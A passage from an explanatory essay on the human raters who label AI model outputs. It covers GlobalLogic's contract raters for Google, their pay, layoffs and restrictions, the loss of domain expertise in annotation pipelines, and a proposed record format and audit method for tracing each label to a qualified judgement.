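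There is no public sign that Google has since restored the old rule. In 2025 the Guardian reported that raters without special expertise were still checking answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises that report, in which one rater described pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again said that the ratings did not directly affect its models. The raters' accounts show that the problem the contractor raised in 2024 persisted, but they are individual testimony and don't show how often such answers contained errors.

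### What a "super rater" is an expert in

GlobalLogic also employs people it calls super raters, whom it began hiring for Google's AI products in 2023. Fraizer writes that they usually have master's or doctoral degrees but do the same kind of work as the generalist raters. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which draws on a Wired investigation, describes them as writers, teachers and other professionals.

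Many of these people are probably very good at judging whether an explanation is clear. But Goldman defines expertise within a particular field, and a doctorate in history doesn't help anyone recognise a drug interaction. A laboratory that is told only that "super raters" checked an answer can't tell whether any of them knew the subject. The title combines general education with specialist competence, which the pipeline needs to record separately.

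Layoffs then removed many of the people who had built up experience. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025, and that the number of raters on its Google contract fell from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 by May. More than 200 others lost their jobs that summer, according to The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025). One of them asked why and heard only that the project was ramping down. Workers allege that the company was retaliating against a campaign for better pay and a union, and at least two have complained to the US National Labor Relations Board. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and the evidence doesn't settle its motive.

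When a rater leaves, for whatever reason, the remaining team loses that rater's knowledge of why borderline answers passed and which parts of the guideline never worked. The team can recover some of this if the rater wrote down reasons, but not if the rater recorded only scores.

GlobalLogic also restricted conversation among the raters who stayed. Two weeks after union members circulated a survey on pay and conditions in January 2025, the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Fraizer reports that it later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while requiring them to be 97% accurate. It makes sense to stop raters from conferring while they label, but not once they have recorded their labels. If ten people then ask what the same instruction means, their questions are the easiest evidence to collect that the instruction is unclear.

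### Who employs the experts, and at what price

Several companies may stand between a laboratory and the person who judges its model's answers. Google pays GlobalLogic, which hires some raters itself and finds others through staffing agencies. In 2025, Google responded to questions about the raters' treatment by saying that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed them and were responsible for their working conditions. Other developers find experts through firms such as Mercor.

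Fraizer reports that the number of contractors on Google's projects is not public. Shannon Wait, an organiser for the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. The union has an interest in the subject. The estimate also covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many of these workers are experts.

Pay depends on how workers are hired as well as on their skill. The Tech Portal reports that people employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies often received $18 to $22 for identical work. This fits Fraizer's report that subcontractors made about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. Generalists started at $16. These are American figures from 2025, and pay elsewhere can be much lower. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies,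 cites reports that workers in the Philippines who labelled driving data for Scale AI earned less than the legal minimum.

Low pay affects which raters stay and how much care they can take, though it doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reported that workers rating Google's earlier chatbot Bard were already complaining in 2023 of hurried reviews for as little as $14 an hour. AFP, the French news agency, notes that most data labellers work as freelancers or on short contracts, without employee protections. They take a risk if they tell a client that its guideline is wrong.

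Whether experts are scarce depends on the subject. The physicists who audited the CritPt benchmark in 2026 had nobody to check a fifth of its challenges, even though GlobalLogic had let go of many people with advanced degrees the year before. Many people have advanced degrees, but few of them know a given branch of condensed matter physics. The thousands of doctorates a vendor advertises are therefore weak evidence that it can judge a particular question.

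Raters may also be unable to tell whether they are suitable for the work, because they don't know what it is for. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that workers had no idea where their work went or how anyone used it. This affects the labels. A pharmacist who thinks she is grading writing style may ignore a missing warning, but she would fail the answer if she knew the labels would decide which medical answers a chatbot gives.

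Companies have reasons for secrecy. Published test questions can leak into training data, and raters who know which company's model wrote an answer may rate it too generously or too harshly. But a company can hide the model's name and still tell raters what their labels will be used to decide. It can also require raters to keep the test questions confidential and still let them report faults in the guidelines.

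### When experts only fill in the form

Developers can lose experts' knowledge even when they have found the right people. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), interviewed AI developers and found that they often reduced domain experts to data collectors, although they were building models to reproduce those experts' knowledge. The study predates today's market for expert raters, so it can't show how common this treatment is now. But developers of any annotation pipeline can make the mistake it identifies, which is to collect experts' answers without checking with them that the questions make sense.

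A pharmacist whose form offers only "correct" and "incorrect" can't report that the right answer depends on the patient's kidney function, or that the guideline should require a question about other medicines before any advice about painkillers. She has to choose one label, and the dataset records a confident verdict that she never held. The developers paid for her expertise but didn't collect the part that would have improved later labels.

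The case for standard tasks is still strong. A fixed form makes raters consider the same points, which probably helped the clinicians who judged chatbot conversations about suicide agree as well as they did. It also lets a team compare raters, find the items they disagree on, and replace someone who leaves. It is much easier for an auditor to check whether a rater followed a written rule than whether an unrecorded intuition was sound.

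Standard tasks save money too. Suppose that 10,000 replies take ten minutes each, that generalists earn $16 an hour and specialists $30, and that a tenth of the replies need a specialist. Having specialists label every reply would cost $50,000, while giving the other nine-tenths to generalists would reduce the total to $29,000. Suitable specialists may cost much more than $30 an hour, which would make the saving larger. But the team can save this money safely only if someone can tell which replies need a specialist. Generalists provide part of that information when they skip a reply, and the team loses it if the form has no skip button.

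Raters' knowledge is lost because annotation forms have no place for anything unexpected, and a team can add one without giving up consistency. The form could let raters mark a question as unanswerable, state what information is missing, or suggest a change to the guideline. These comments only help if someone with authority over the guideline reads them.

### Records that lead back to a competent judgement

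For an outsider to trace a label, the laboratory has to keep more than the label and the rater's job title. A useful record for the reply about apixaban and diclofenac might look like this:

| What the team records | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact question, reply and version of the guideline | Guideline 3.2, with the drug section by a hospital pharmacist |
| A code for the rater, with evidence of competence in this subject | Rater 214, licensed pharmacist, 46 of 50 on a test of drug interactions |
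| What the rater judged and what they left out | Safety only; no judgement of tone |
| The reason and the source | Omits bleeding risk; Micromedex grades the pair as major |
| All labels before discussion, and who settled the dispute | Two passes and one fail; a senior pharmacist decided on "incorrect" |
| Any help from an AI system | None declared |
| The purpose of the label | Testing medical answers before release |

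A second pharmacist could use this record to challenge the judgement about the interaction, the choice of Micromedex or the way the dispute ended. The code protects the rater's privacy, and an independent auditor could hold the list that connects codes to people. The record shows whether the chain of trust ends with someone who claimed to have the evidence, and what that evidence was. It can't prove that the judgement was right, and raters can misreport their AI use.

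If writing down a reason takes one minute per label and everyone earns $30 an hour, reasons for all 10,000 replies would take about 167 hours and add $5,000. Requiring reasons only for the 1,000 specialist replies would cost about $500, much less than finding new experts to relabel them.

Developers currently disclose mostly information about raters as a group. OpenAI did this for the professionals behind its GDPval test, and academic papers usually state the raters' level of expertise. This information is useful, but a reader can't use it to find out whether someone who knew the subject judged a particular label.

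An auditor could measure this gap directly by drawing 50 labels at random and asking the laboratory to trace each one to a reason given by a qualified person. If the laboratory couldn't trace ten of them, the share of untraceable labels in the whole dataset would probably be between 11% and 33%. An auditor with no training in pharmacy could still use this method to find labels that no pharmacist had reviewed.
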